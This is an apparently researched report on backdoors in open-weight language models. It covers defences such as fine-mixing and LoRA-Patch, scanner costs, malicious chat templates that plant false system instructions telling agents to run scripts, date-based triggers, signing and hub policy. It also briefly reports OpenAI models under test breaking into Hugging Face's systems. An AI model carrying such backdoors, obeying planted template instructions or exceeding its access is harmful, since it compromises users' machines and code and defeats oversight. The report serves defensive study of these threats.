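Adapters allow removal methods that depend on a trusted base model. Sun and colleagues tested fine-mixing, which blends the backdoored weights with the clean pretrained ones and then trains the result on clean data. On a Llama-2-7B sentiment adapter, it cut attack success from 100% to 7.2%, and accuracy was 96.1%. It beat the two other training methods they tried, but it needed 2,500 clean examples per class. The ability to classify film reviews as positive or negative is easy to preserve through blending. A more specialised adapter might lose more of its usefulness, because mixing in the base weights dilutes both the backdoor and the useful things the adapter learned.

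*LoRA-Patch* leaves the weights alone and corrects the model's activations while it runs. It needs the trusted base model, a few hundred harmless prompts and a set of harmful ones. At each layer it computes a refusal direction, the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones:

r = mean(h, harmful) − mean(h, harmless)

It does this for the base model and for the model with the suspect adapter. Call the base model's direction b, scaled to length one, and let o be the part of the suspect model's direction that is at right angles to b, also scaled to length one. In the last eight layers, the patch then changes every activation h to

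h + 1.1 b + 0.6 o

This pushes the adapted model back towards refusing requests that the base model would refuse. The table gives attack success rates averaged over five kinds of backdoor, all of which make a model comply with harmful requests.

| Model | Maths adapters, no defence | Maths adapters, patched | Commonsense adapters, no defence | Commonsense adapters, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
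| Llama 3 8B | 76.8% | 39.0% | 73.5% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% | 40.2% | 75.4% | 60.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.2% | 50.1% | 78.6% | 71.1% |

The patch lowered maths accuracy by one to two points and barely changed accuracy on the commonsense questions. But a backdoor that still works on 40% of triggered prompts remains usable, and the patch hardly helped on the Mistral commonsense adapters. The choice of layers also matters. Patching the middle layers instead of the last eight stopped every attack but reduced maths accuracy to zero.

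The method would not obviously help against a backdoor unrelated to refusal. The base model would not have refused to write an extra line in a kernel patch or an email to an outside address, so pushing the model towards refusal may not remove such a backdoor.

The refusal direction might still serve as a warning sign. On Llama 3.1 8B, all five backdoored adapters turned it further from the base model's direction than a clean adapter did. Hughes and colleagues measured its length instead of its angle, and found the difference between clean and backdoored models too small to use. Both findings can be true, but the first relies on a comparison with one clean adapter on one model, which is weak evidence for a detector.

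### The cost of checking a model

The detection methods cost little to run, though some cost more than the attack. On the same rented H100 as in the training estimates, an 8-billion-parameter model processes roughly 19,000 tokens a second, because reading or writing a token needs only the forward pass.

Microsoft's scan generates 510 outputs. If each is 500 tokens long, and the scanner then tests 5,000 candidates on three questions at 70 tokens each, the scan processes about 1.3 million tokens, which takes just over a minute. Generation is usually much slower than that. At a tenth of the speed, the scan takes 12 minutes and costs about 80 cents.

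A ToxScreen-style search for a trigger is much more expensive. Trying each of 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million prompts. At 150 tokens each, including the answer, that takes eight hours and costs $32, not counting the use of a second model to grade the answers. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the same search would cost about $280.

| Method | What the defender must have | Rough compute cost for an 8-billion-parameter model |
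|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The model's files | Under $1 |
| Lelle's probe test | The claimed task, the harm feared, clean adapters to set the cut-off | Under 10 cents |
| Lelle's weight statistic | Clean adapters for the same base model and rank | Next to nothing |
| PEFTGuard | Hundreds or thousands of example adapters | Perhaps $1,000 once per base model, then cents |
| ToxScreen's token look-up | The harm feared | $32 or more |
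| Comparison with the original | The true base model | Next to nothing, but two 16 GB downloads |
| Planting and removing a second backdoor | Training data that the defender writes | A few dollars |
| *LoRA-Patch* | The base model, harmful and harmless prompts | About 2 cents |

The figure for the probe test assumes 42 phrases tried on 60 injections. Lelle used the same number of phrases to study how the backdoor generalises. The figure for PEFTGuard assumes 1,000 example adapters at $1 each. The last row comes from a measured 15-second run that used 23 GB of memory, which would just fit on a gaming card.

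Training a backdoored adapter for a model of this size costs about a dollar, so attacker and defender spend similar amounts on GPU time, except where the defender has to search for the trigger token by token. The defender's other costs are larger. Anyone who changes a model to remove a backdoor has to check that the model still works, and the general benchmarks for that cost $12 to $36 by the earlier estimate. False alarms add to the cost. If investigating one takes two hours at $50 an hour, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean models adds $1 to the cost of each model checked. A detector that wrongly flags 20% adds $20, and the test of Microsoft's scanner on 13 clean models was too small to rule out a rate that high.

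How much a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor depends on how well the scanner detects that type of backdoor. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor that gives a fixed reply, and the scanner catches 88% of those, a model that passes has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of having one. For a backdoor that is triggered by a subject and gives a different reply each time, a clean scan may barely lower the chance. Attackers can also adapt to scanners whose workings are public, so catch rates on today's test models will probably overstate how well the same scanners do later.

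## What has been found on public model hubs

Researchers tested the scanners described above mostly on models they had backdoored themselves. On Hugging Face, security companies have found malware in the files of hundreds of models and attackers' instructions in the chat templates of some models. Nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which a real attacker planted a backdoor in a model's weights.

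### Models, copies and downloads

Hugging Face hosted 2.96 million public model repositories in August 2026, up from 2.43 million in January, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the company's mid-year report. If Lelle's figure of hundreds of thousands of LoRA files is right, adapters make up a sizeable minority of those repositories.

Few of these models have many users. In August, 85.6% of them had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and about 44,000 repositories (1.5%) accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. In March, Hugging Face (2026) put the share with fewer than 200 downloads at about half, so the two reports probably count differently. By either count, few people are likely to download a model that an attacker uploads under an unknown name.

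Download totals are a poor guide to how many people use a model. Friedman points out in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that they count how often a model's files are fetched, so an automated test that fetches the model on every run adds a download each time. The most downloaded model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers for search. It had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months.

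Much of what people download is a republished version of someone else's model. Hugging Face reports that developers unaffiliated with a company or university accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025, in charts that draw on *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). Many of these developers adapt base models, or store them at fewer bits per weight to fit smaller machines, and then republish them.

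The hub has 28,531 conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on one's own computer, 54 of them published by Qwen itself. Constellation Research, citing the August report, puts the number of models derived from Qwen at 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). The total depends on what counts as a derivative.

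More than 9,000 models carry the label "abliterated", and people do run models without refusals. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys studied open models on internet-accessible computers for 293 days and found hundreds whose safeguards had been explicitly removed, according to *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Newsmax.

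### Malware in model files

Security reports most often cite a figure from JFrog, a software supply-chain company. *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, by Verma and Patel, reports it as 400 models containing malicious code out of more than a million on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,500. JFrog's latest annual report raises the count to 495, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Software Supply Chain Threats Escalate in 2026*.

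These are counts of files with dangerous code in them, and some of the files are harmless or experimental. JFrog gives the example of a benign test model marked "Unsafe". Security researchers also upload their own attacks to prove a point or earn a reward. Scanners also miss malicious files. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models that gave an outsider remote access to the user's computer and had apparently been on the hub for more than eight months. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged them, and the company has since improved it.

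LoRA files have also carried malware. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, May 2026) described a repository with two files named as LoRA weights. Opening them ran commands, read sensitive files and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but it was still public when Ali reported it. The attack used the old pickle format, so it needed no training or trigger.

The best-documented case came two days later. In April, OpenAI had released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake version whose page copied OpenAI's almost word for word. The main difference was an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

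The fake repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers "almost certainly" inflated, and 657 of the accounts that liked the repository had names that fitted one of two automatic patterns. The number of real victims is therefore unknown and could be a tiny fraction of the downloads.

HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with a nearly identical script, several posing as versions of Qwen or DeepSeek models. One of the servers had links to an earlier campaign on npm, a registry of JavaScript packages. HiddenLayer takes this as a sign that the attackers were targeting open-source software more broadly. The malware was in a script stored alongside the model, so even a perfect detector of backdoored weights would have missed it.

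### Altered templates in November 2026

A more recent campaign came closer to a backdoor. In late November 2026, the security researcher Düzgün scanned 3.27 million public repositories and found five malicious ones. Together they had 2,428 downloads, according to the Russian report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), an average of nearly 500 each, which is more than most models on the hub ever get.

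Two of the five, which the attacker had named "abliterated" and "Uncensored", had a Windows program attached after the weights, in a part of the file that model software doesn't read. The attacker altered the chat template to instruct the model to start every answer with a command that would extract and run the program. The user still had to copy and run the command. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a Japanese summary, says the attacker uploaded these models on 14 and 16 November with the malware already inside, and changed the templates on 26 November. The Hong Kong journalist 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, says instead that the files were clean at first. In both accounts, the attack became active after people had started downloading the models.

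The other three repositories offered coding models with no program attached, and their templates targeted agents. 黃 reports that when a conversation contained certain words, the template inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script. Düzgün could not establish what the script did. To the victim, this is a backdoor with a trigger and a hidden behaviour. It resembles the agent that ProjectDiscovery built by training a model, but the attacker created it by editing a text file. Hugging Face had removed all five repositories by 29 November, by which time downloads had reached 2,807.

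*Canary*, an undated project page, reports a wider search for templates of this kind. The search found 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models, or about one per 7,700 models.

| Scan | Models covered | What it looked for | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog, older count | More than a million | Malicious code in files | About 400 |
| JFrog, latest report | – | Malicious code in files | 495 |
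| Düzgün | 3.27 million | Hidden programs and suspicious templates | 5 |
| *Canary* | 185,000 | Templates that change the model's answers | 24 |

The totals differ because the scans looked for different things. None tested whether training or editing had put a hidden behaviour into the weights. Hodgkinson, who also studied GGUF templates at scale, explicitly excluded weights and training data.

### No confirmed weight backdoor

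A web search and a news search on 6 December 2026 found no confirmed case of a real attacker using a backdoor in a language model's weights. Two searches can easily miss a case, especially one reported in another language or known only to the victim, but security companies would have good reason to publicise the first one. In July, Semgrep knew of no deliberate poisoning of a widely used open model. ITPro reports that Microsoft had not seen anyone use Lazarus by November, but that covers only one technique, which Microsoft had only just made public.

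PoisonGPT was uploaded to a public model hub in 2023, so it is possible to upload a model with altered weights. It is not known whether an attacker has done this without disclosing it.

### Easier methods, or attacks that nobody can see

Evidence from the past year supports the idea that attackers don't need weight backdoors. Malware takes over a computer the first time someone runs it, whereas a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears. The templates from November required no training, and an even cruder campaign followed within days. On 29 and 30 November, attackers used 175 accounts to post 3,501 pages advertising fake game cheats on Hugging Face, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. The pages led visitors to a password-stealing program, and the scheme didn't depend on a working AI model.

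Training costs can't explain the absence. A LoRA run on a small model has cost a few dollars or less since 2024 and is probably less trouble than registering 175 accounts.

Easier methods don't serve every purpose, though. A program that steals passwords doesn't help an attacker who wants flawed code in other companies' software, or a model that gives slanted answers about a politician. Such an attacker would want to stay unnoticed for months, and a backdoor in the weights suits that aim better. Hubs are also getting better at finding malware and suspicious templates, which makes backdooring the weights relatively more attractive.

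The other explanation is that backdoored models are already on the hub and nobody has recognised them. The scans in the table would have reported zero weight backdoors no matter how many there were. Verma and Patel note that many organisations test a model only on the task they want it for. When a backdoored model does misbehave, it may look like an ordinary mistake or a prompt injection. Microsoft presented its scanner in February as groundwork for detecting backdoored models at scale, but its published tests covered 60 models.

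How much the silence should reassure anyone depends on the chance that an existing attack would have come to light. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that attackers have or have not used weight backdoors, and let d be the chance that such attacks would by now have led to a confirmed public case. Hearing of none changes the probability to

(1 − d) / (2 − d)

If d is 5%, the probability falls only from 50% to 49%. If d is 60%, it falls to 29%.

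The value of d should differ between kinds of backdoor. An agent that sends out passwords leaves traces in network logs that an investigator may follow back to the model, while a model that writes a subtly flawed line of code leaves nothing that points back to it. So the lack of confirmed cases is some evidence against widespread password-stealing backdoors but almost none against ones that leave no such trace. For ordinary criminals, whose behaviour on the hub is visible, the better explanation is that they have easier methods. For patient attackers, the evidence doesn't favour either explanation.

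### What a survey would have to measure

A survey that could separate the two explanations would have to test weights for behaviour, on a large sample, with a known detection rate. If the scanner catches a share s of backdoored models and finds none, then ruling out a rate of p with about 95% confidence takes roughly

n = 3 / (p × s)

models. Take p as one in 2,500, the rate JFrog found for malicious code. With Microsoft's 88% detection rate for backdoors that give a fixed reply, the survey needs about 8,500 models. If the scanner catches only a tenth of the backdoors triggered by a subject, it needs 75,000 to say the same about those. At the earlier estimate of 80 cents for an 8-billion-parameter model, scanning would cost about $7,000 in the first case and $60,000 in the second.

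Checking false alarms could cost more than the scanning. A scanner that wrongly flags 1% of clean models would produce about 85 false alarms among 8,500 models. Checking them would cost about $8,500, assuming each takes two hours and costs $100. At a 20% false-positive rate, it would cost $170,000. Kevin Kirkwood, the Exabeam security chief who thought Microsoft's framing overstated, told ITPro that Microsoft had recommended using AI agents to audit models but gave "no operational detection rates, false-positive rates, or costs".

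The choice of models matters as much as the number. A random sample of the hub would consist mostly of models that almost nobody uses, so the survey should draw from the roughly 44,000 repositories that account for nearly all downloads. Within those, it should sample copies uploaded by individuals, adapters and "abliterated" models separately, because people are most likely to get a stranger's weights from them. It would also need to scan repositories more than once, since the November attacker changed the files after people had begun downloading them.

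The scanner's detection rate should be measured as part of the survey. An outside team could make several kinds of backdoored models, keep them off the hub, and mix them into the sample without telling the people running the scanner. If the scanner found most of those models and nothing on the hub, the case that attackers use easier methods would be much stronger. If it missed them, finding nothing on the hub would be little evidence that the hub has no backdoored models.

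A positive result would also need checking, because some backdoored models on the hub will be research projects. A warning on the model's page would usually identify these. Others may have triggers that nobody intended, such as a phrase that recurred in the training data.

Even a good survey would show only that backdoored models exist, because the hub has no record of what happens after a download. To find out whether anyone has used one, investigators need incident records that include the exact input to the model and a hash of its weights. They could then run that input several times through both the suspect copy and the original base model, using the same template. If both issue the harmful command, the likely cause is an instruction hidden in the input. If only the copy does, there is reason to suspect its weights.

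## What low cost means for users, hubs and regulators

Computing costs are too low to be a meaningful deterrent to planting a backdoor. Even if GPU prices rose a hundredfold, the one-dollar training run would cost about $100, which many students could afford. Getting people to run the backdoored model is harder, and defenders can make it harder still. The difficulty depends on who published the file, whether anyone has altered it since, and what the model can do once it is running.

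### Getting the right files

Users who download weights from the original developer avoid the simplest attacks, in which a stranger offers a modified copy, but they still have to check the account's exact name. A model's popularity doesn't show that it is genuine, since a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter topped Hugging Face's trending list.

Someone who needs a fine-tune that the developer doesn't offer has to trust a stranger to some extent. They can reduce the risk by downloading an adapter instead of a merged checkpoint and adding it to a base model from the developer. Every other weight then comes from a known source, and the user can switch the adapter off to compare answers, but the adapter can still hold a complete backdoor.

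A hash shows that a file matches a reference copy, so it is only as useful as the reference. Hugging Face's command-line tool can compare files on a user's machine with the checksums on the hub. This catches a damaged download or a local change, but if an attacker has taken over the publisher's account, the hub's checksums will match the attacker's files. A user who kept the hash from an earlier download would notice the change.

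Users can also pin a model, which means telling their software to fetch one exact revision instead of the latest. Pinning would have protected anyone already using an earlier revision from the November attacker's altered templates. It also helps against a flaw that Zafran Security found in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, the library checked a repository for custom code in one request and loaded the files in another. A publisher who changed the files in the 0.3 seconds between the two could get unreviewed code to run. If both requests fetch the same pinned revision, the publisher can't swap the files between them. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in May.

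A file's hash doesn't cover anything the file downloads later. The fake Privacy Filter's script got its instructions from a public text-sharing site, so the attackers could change what it did without changing the repository (The Hacker News, *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face*, 2026). The hashes of the repository's files would therefore have stayed the same.

### Signatures

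A signature ties a set of hashes to a publisher. Nvidia uses a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which works like this:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file, including the weights, the configuration and the tokeniser (which splits text into tokens), and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The software signs the whole bundle with the publisher's key, or with a login identity through Sigstore, an open-source signing project.
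3. The user's software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature against the identity that the user expects.

The check fails if anyone changes a single weight or a chat template stored with the model. But the user has to know which identity to expect. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a tool in which the user supplies the identity as part of the command. Someone who enters a look-alike's identity will get a valid result for the look-alike's model.

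A signature proves where a model came from and that it has not been altered since signing, but not that it behaves well. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the check as confirming that a model is exactly what its creators intended. An attacker can sign an adapter as easily as anyone else, and a backdoor the creator intended would pass the check.

The developer's signature also stops matching when someone makes a legitimate change to the model. Merging an adapter or converting a model to GGUF changes the file, and much of what people download is a conversion or a fine-tune. The person who made the new version can sign it, but users then have to trust that person.

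The table shows how three of these checks perform against four ways of delivering a backdoor.

| Attack | Taking weights from the developer | Comparing with an earlier hash | Checking the developer's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's backdoored adapter | Avoids it | No help | No help, since the stranger isn't the developer |
| A look-alike account | Avoids it, if the user checks the name | No help to a new user | Catches it |
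| Takeover of the developer's account | No help | Catches it for existing users | Catches it, unless the attacker can also sign as the developer |
| Poisoned data in the developer's own training | No help | No help | No help |

### Testing in the setting of use

Before relying on a model, a user can run it on their own work, with their own system prompt, tools and template. If a share q of the user's ordinary inputs contains the trigger, the chance that n test prompts include it at least once is

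1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For a Linux kernel developer trying one of Mada's models, the probability q that a prompt contains the trigger is close to 1, so a single prompt is enough. If one prompt in a hundred contains the trigger, 300 prompts will include it at least once about 95% of the time. If only the attacker would type the trigger, q is zero and the user's prompts will never include it.

The tester also has to notice the hidden behaviour. Mada's extra line is easy to miss in a patch that fixes the bug. It would stand out if the tester gave the same prompt to the original model and compared the two patches.

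Some triggers depend on the date. *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026) reports that the agent in Microsoft's demonstration worked normally until the year reached 2027. A test with today's date would miss such a trigger, though a tester could add prompts that give later dates. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft recommends tests designed to uncover hidden triggers. The tester still has to guess what kind of trigger to try.

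### Limiting a running agent

Limits on what an agent can do work whether or not anyone has found the backdoor. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Jeremy Powell, security chief at the software company Sumo Logic, said afterwards that the defences that mattered were "the unglamorous ones": controlling outgoing traffic, separating systems from one another and handling credentials carefully.

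Each of these limits a different part of the damage. A rule that lets a coding agent reach only a few approved sites would have stopped ProjectDiscovery's agent from fetching its script, unless the attackers had put the script on an approved site. Separating systems keeps a compromised agent away from machines it has no reason to use. Short-lived credentials with narrow permissions are less useful to a thief. Hugging Face now renews its administrators' access tokens more often for this reason, according to Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*.

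The main drawback of isolating an agent is inconvenience, because without network access it can't install a library or look up documentation. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft also wants a person to approve risky actions. But running commands is most of a coding agent's job, and someone who has to approve hundreds of them a day will probably stop reading them. Isolation would then protect users better than approval, because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

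None of these limits stops flawed code that people go on to ship, so the output still needs review.

### What hubs do now

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository for malware each time the repository changes, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. It also checks for malicious code in pickle files and for leaked passwords and access keys. It publishes results from outside scanners too, including JFrog's, which its *Third-party scanner* page describes as examining the code inside model files. None of these scans tests what the weights do, and the site's security documentation lists no check that compares an uploaded model with its base model.

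Uploaders can sign their changes with GPG, a widely used signing tool, and get a "Verified" badge. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* tells them to register their key in their account settings, so someone who took over an account could presumably register a new key and get the same badge. A downloader might also take "Verified" to mean that someone has checked the model.

Nightwatch, Hugging Face's paid service for business customers, monitors company accounts for suspicious activity. Clubic's *Après l'attaque par des agents IA, Hugging Face a lancé un redoutable* describes one of the company's examples, in which a private dataset became public from an address in Singapore eight minutes after the same account had logged in from Paris. Nightwatch could catch the takeover of a publisher's account, but it doesn't help users who download a stranger's adapter.

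Hugging Face's content policy doesn't help against backdoors either. It bans models designed for attacks on computer systems, and in October the company removed a model whose page advertised it for "offensive cyber". *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that many similar models remain. Moderators can find these models by their descriptions, but a backdoored model's description would look like any other.

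Other hubs do more to verify where models come from. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Nvidia's NGC and Google's Kaggle have added model signing, and Google (2025) planned to add it to the upload process of other model hubs. Microsoft's Foundry platform checks models' origins and admits only trusted publishers, and Microsoft is developing cryptographic signatures and automatic weight analysis for it. Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, but the deal had not closed by early December. If it closes, the largest public hub will belong to a company that already signs the models in its own catalogue.

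### What hubs could add

A hub can compare a model with its base more easily than a user can, because it often already stores both. To do this, it would have to require uploaders to declare the base model and its exact version. How much the comparison reveals depends on what the uploader claims to have done.

| Uploader's claim | What the hub can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| An unchanged copy | The hashes match the developer's | Whether the original is safe |
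| A conversion to another format | Repeating the conversion gives the same weights | Whether the original is safe |
| An adapter | The named base exists and the matrices fit it | What the adapter does |
| A merged adapter | The difference from the base has low rank | What the difference does |
| A full fine-tune | The weights plausibly descend from the named base | What the changes do |

A hub could gain the most from checking copies and conversions. These aren't supposed to change a model beyond rounding, so a hub could automatically confirm that a copy matches its source. Nearly all the GGUF conversions of Qwen models on Hugging Face come from uploaders other than Qwen. A hub that stored the source models could repeat the conversions if uploaders recorded the tool and settings they used.

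A hub could then label each file by what it had confirmed, for example "verified copy of", "fine-tune of" or "unverified". The label should describe only the file's origin, because users might otherwise read "fine-tune of" as a sign that the model is safe.

ITPro reports that Microsoft also advises hubs to scan every upload for unusual neurons, weight patterns or behaviour, and to warn users that other people's checkpoints can be unsafe. Scanning would be affordable. Hugging Face gained about 530,000 models between January and August 2026, or roughly 2,500 a day. At the earlier estimate of 80 cents for an 8-billion-parameter model, scanning every new model would cost about $2,000 a day, or $730,000 a year.

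Investigating false alarms would probably cost more than scanning. If the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of models and each investigation cost $100, the hub would spend another $2,500 a day. At 20%, it would spend $50,000 a day, or about $18 million a year. A hub could start with the 44,000 or so most downloaded models, which would cost about $35,000 to scan once. Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam pointed out to ITPro that catching experimental backdoors doesn't show that a scanner would catch one designed to evade it.

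Limiting uploads to verified members would be stricter. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, worries that repeated attacks will push open platforms in this direction. Independent researchers and hobbyists would find it harder to take part, as Clubic notes. GitHub left npm, its JavaScript registry, open but tightened the rules for publishing, cancelled old access tokens and shortened the life of new ones. Labels would also let anonymous uploaders keep publishing, while showing users which files nobody had checked.

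### Why compute thresholds miss this kind of training

Regulators often use the amount of compute used to train a model to decide which developers have legal duties. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act, someone who significantly modifies another developer's model becomes the "provider" of the new model, with a provider's obligations. The indicative test for a significant change is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

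Take a model with N parameters that its developer trained on T tokens, which takes about 6NT operations. A LoRA run on t tokens takes about 4Nt. It crosses the line when

4Nt > 6NT / 3

or when t is more than half of T. The model's size cancels out. The 8-billion-parameter model in the cost example had 15 trillion pretraining tokens, so a LoRA run would need more than 7.5 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. The worked example used 7.5 million, a million times fewer. A third of the original compute would cost about $900,000 at the earlier rental prices, while the LoRA run costs about a dollar.

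Modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute use a fixed threshold. It is a third of 10²³ operations (3.3 × 10²²) for most general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The lower threshold is about 90,000 to 140,000 times the compute used in the worked example. Fine-tuning the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 on the same data would still use less than 1/30,000 of that threshold.

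The European Commission set a high threshold to avoid burdening people who adapt models, not to find tampering. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The guidelines aren't legally binding, though the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Compute isn't the only criterion, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The underlying question is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A good backdoor doesn't change generality or capabilities. It could raise systemic risk if many companies ran the model, but a regulator would first have to know about the backdoor.

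Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't help, because backdoored and legitimate fine-tunes use the same compute. A limit low enough to catch a one-dollar backdoor run would also cover nearly every legitimate fine-tune. Modifiers who become providers have to document their changes and their new training data, but an attacker could leave out the poisoned examples.

Rules about provenance would help more. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's provider is the developer who uploads it, not the site that hosts it, so hubs don't take on a provider's duties for what others upload. The Act also exempts many open-source providers from giving technical documentation to companies that build on their models, unless the model poses systemic risk. Lawmakers could ask developers to publish signed hashes with each release and ask large hubs to record each model's declared base. These duties would make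 it easier to tell a developer's own files from altered copies, though they wouldn't expose a backdoor in a stranger's adapter.

### The dispute over open weights

Some proposals would restrict open models altogether. In July 2026 the US government signalled that it might put Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and Beijing was reportedly considering export controls on its own open models (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Neither plan was aimed at tampering. The American complaint was that Chinese companies were training their models on the outputs of US ones.

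If a developer had to withdraw its official files, tampering could become easier, because people who wanted the model would get it from copies and newcomers would have no original to compare them with. Signed hashes published before the withdrawal would partly solve this.

The strongest safety argument against open weights is that nobody can control them after release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open models often go through many rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes across several countries. This gives a single person more chances to add a backdoor and makes it harder to work out who is responsible. Developers also can't recall an open model. When testers found in 2025 that an update to GPT-4o made it flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version.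 It can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month.

However, open weights also make the checks possible. Anyone can scan them, subtract the base model's weights, or keep one version for years. Users of a closed model can do none of this. They have to trust that the provider's training data was clean and that nobody has altered the weights on its servers, and that trust can be misplaced. In October, hackers broke into Fireworks, a company that trains and runs open models for its customers, and saw some customers' unfinished model weights, Clubic reports. Attackers who can read stored weights may be close to being able to change them.

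Running a model in-house also keeps data private. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked the analysis because it involved real attack commands. The company instead ran GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own hardware to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, and none of the sensitive data left the company.

For backdoors in particular, the case for open weights is stronger than the case against. The cheap attacks depend on people accepting altered copies. Users who get signed files from the developer avoid those copies and can still inspect what they run. Closed models have the advantage when the backdoor is in the developer's own release, because a provider that found it could replace the model for every customer at once. The developer of an open model could only publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, and thousands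 of fine-tunes built on the old version might still carry the backdoor.
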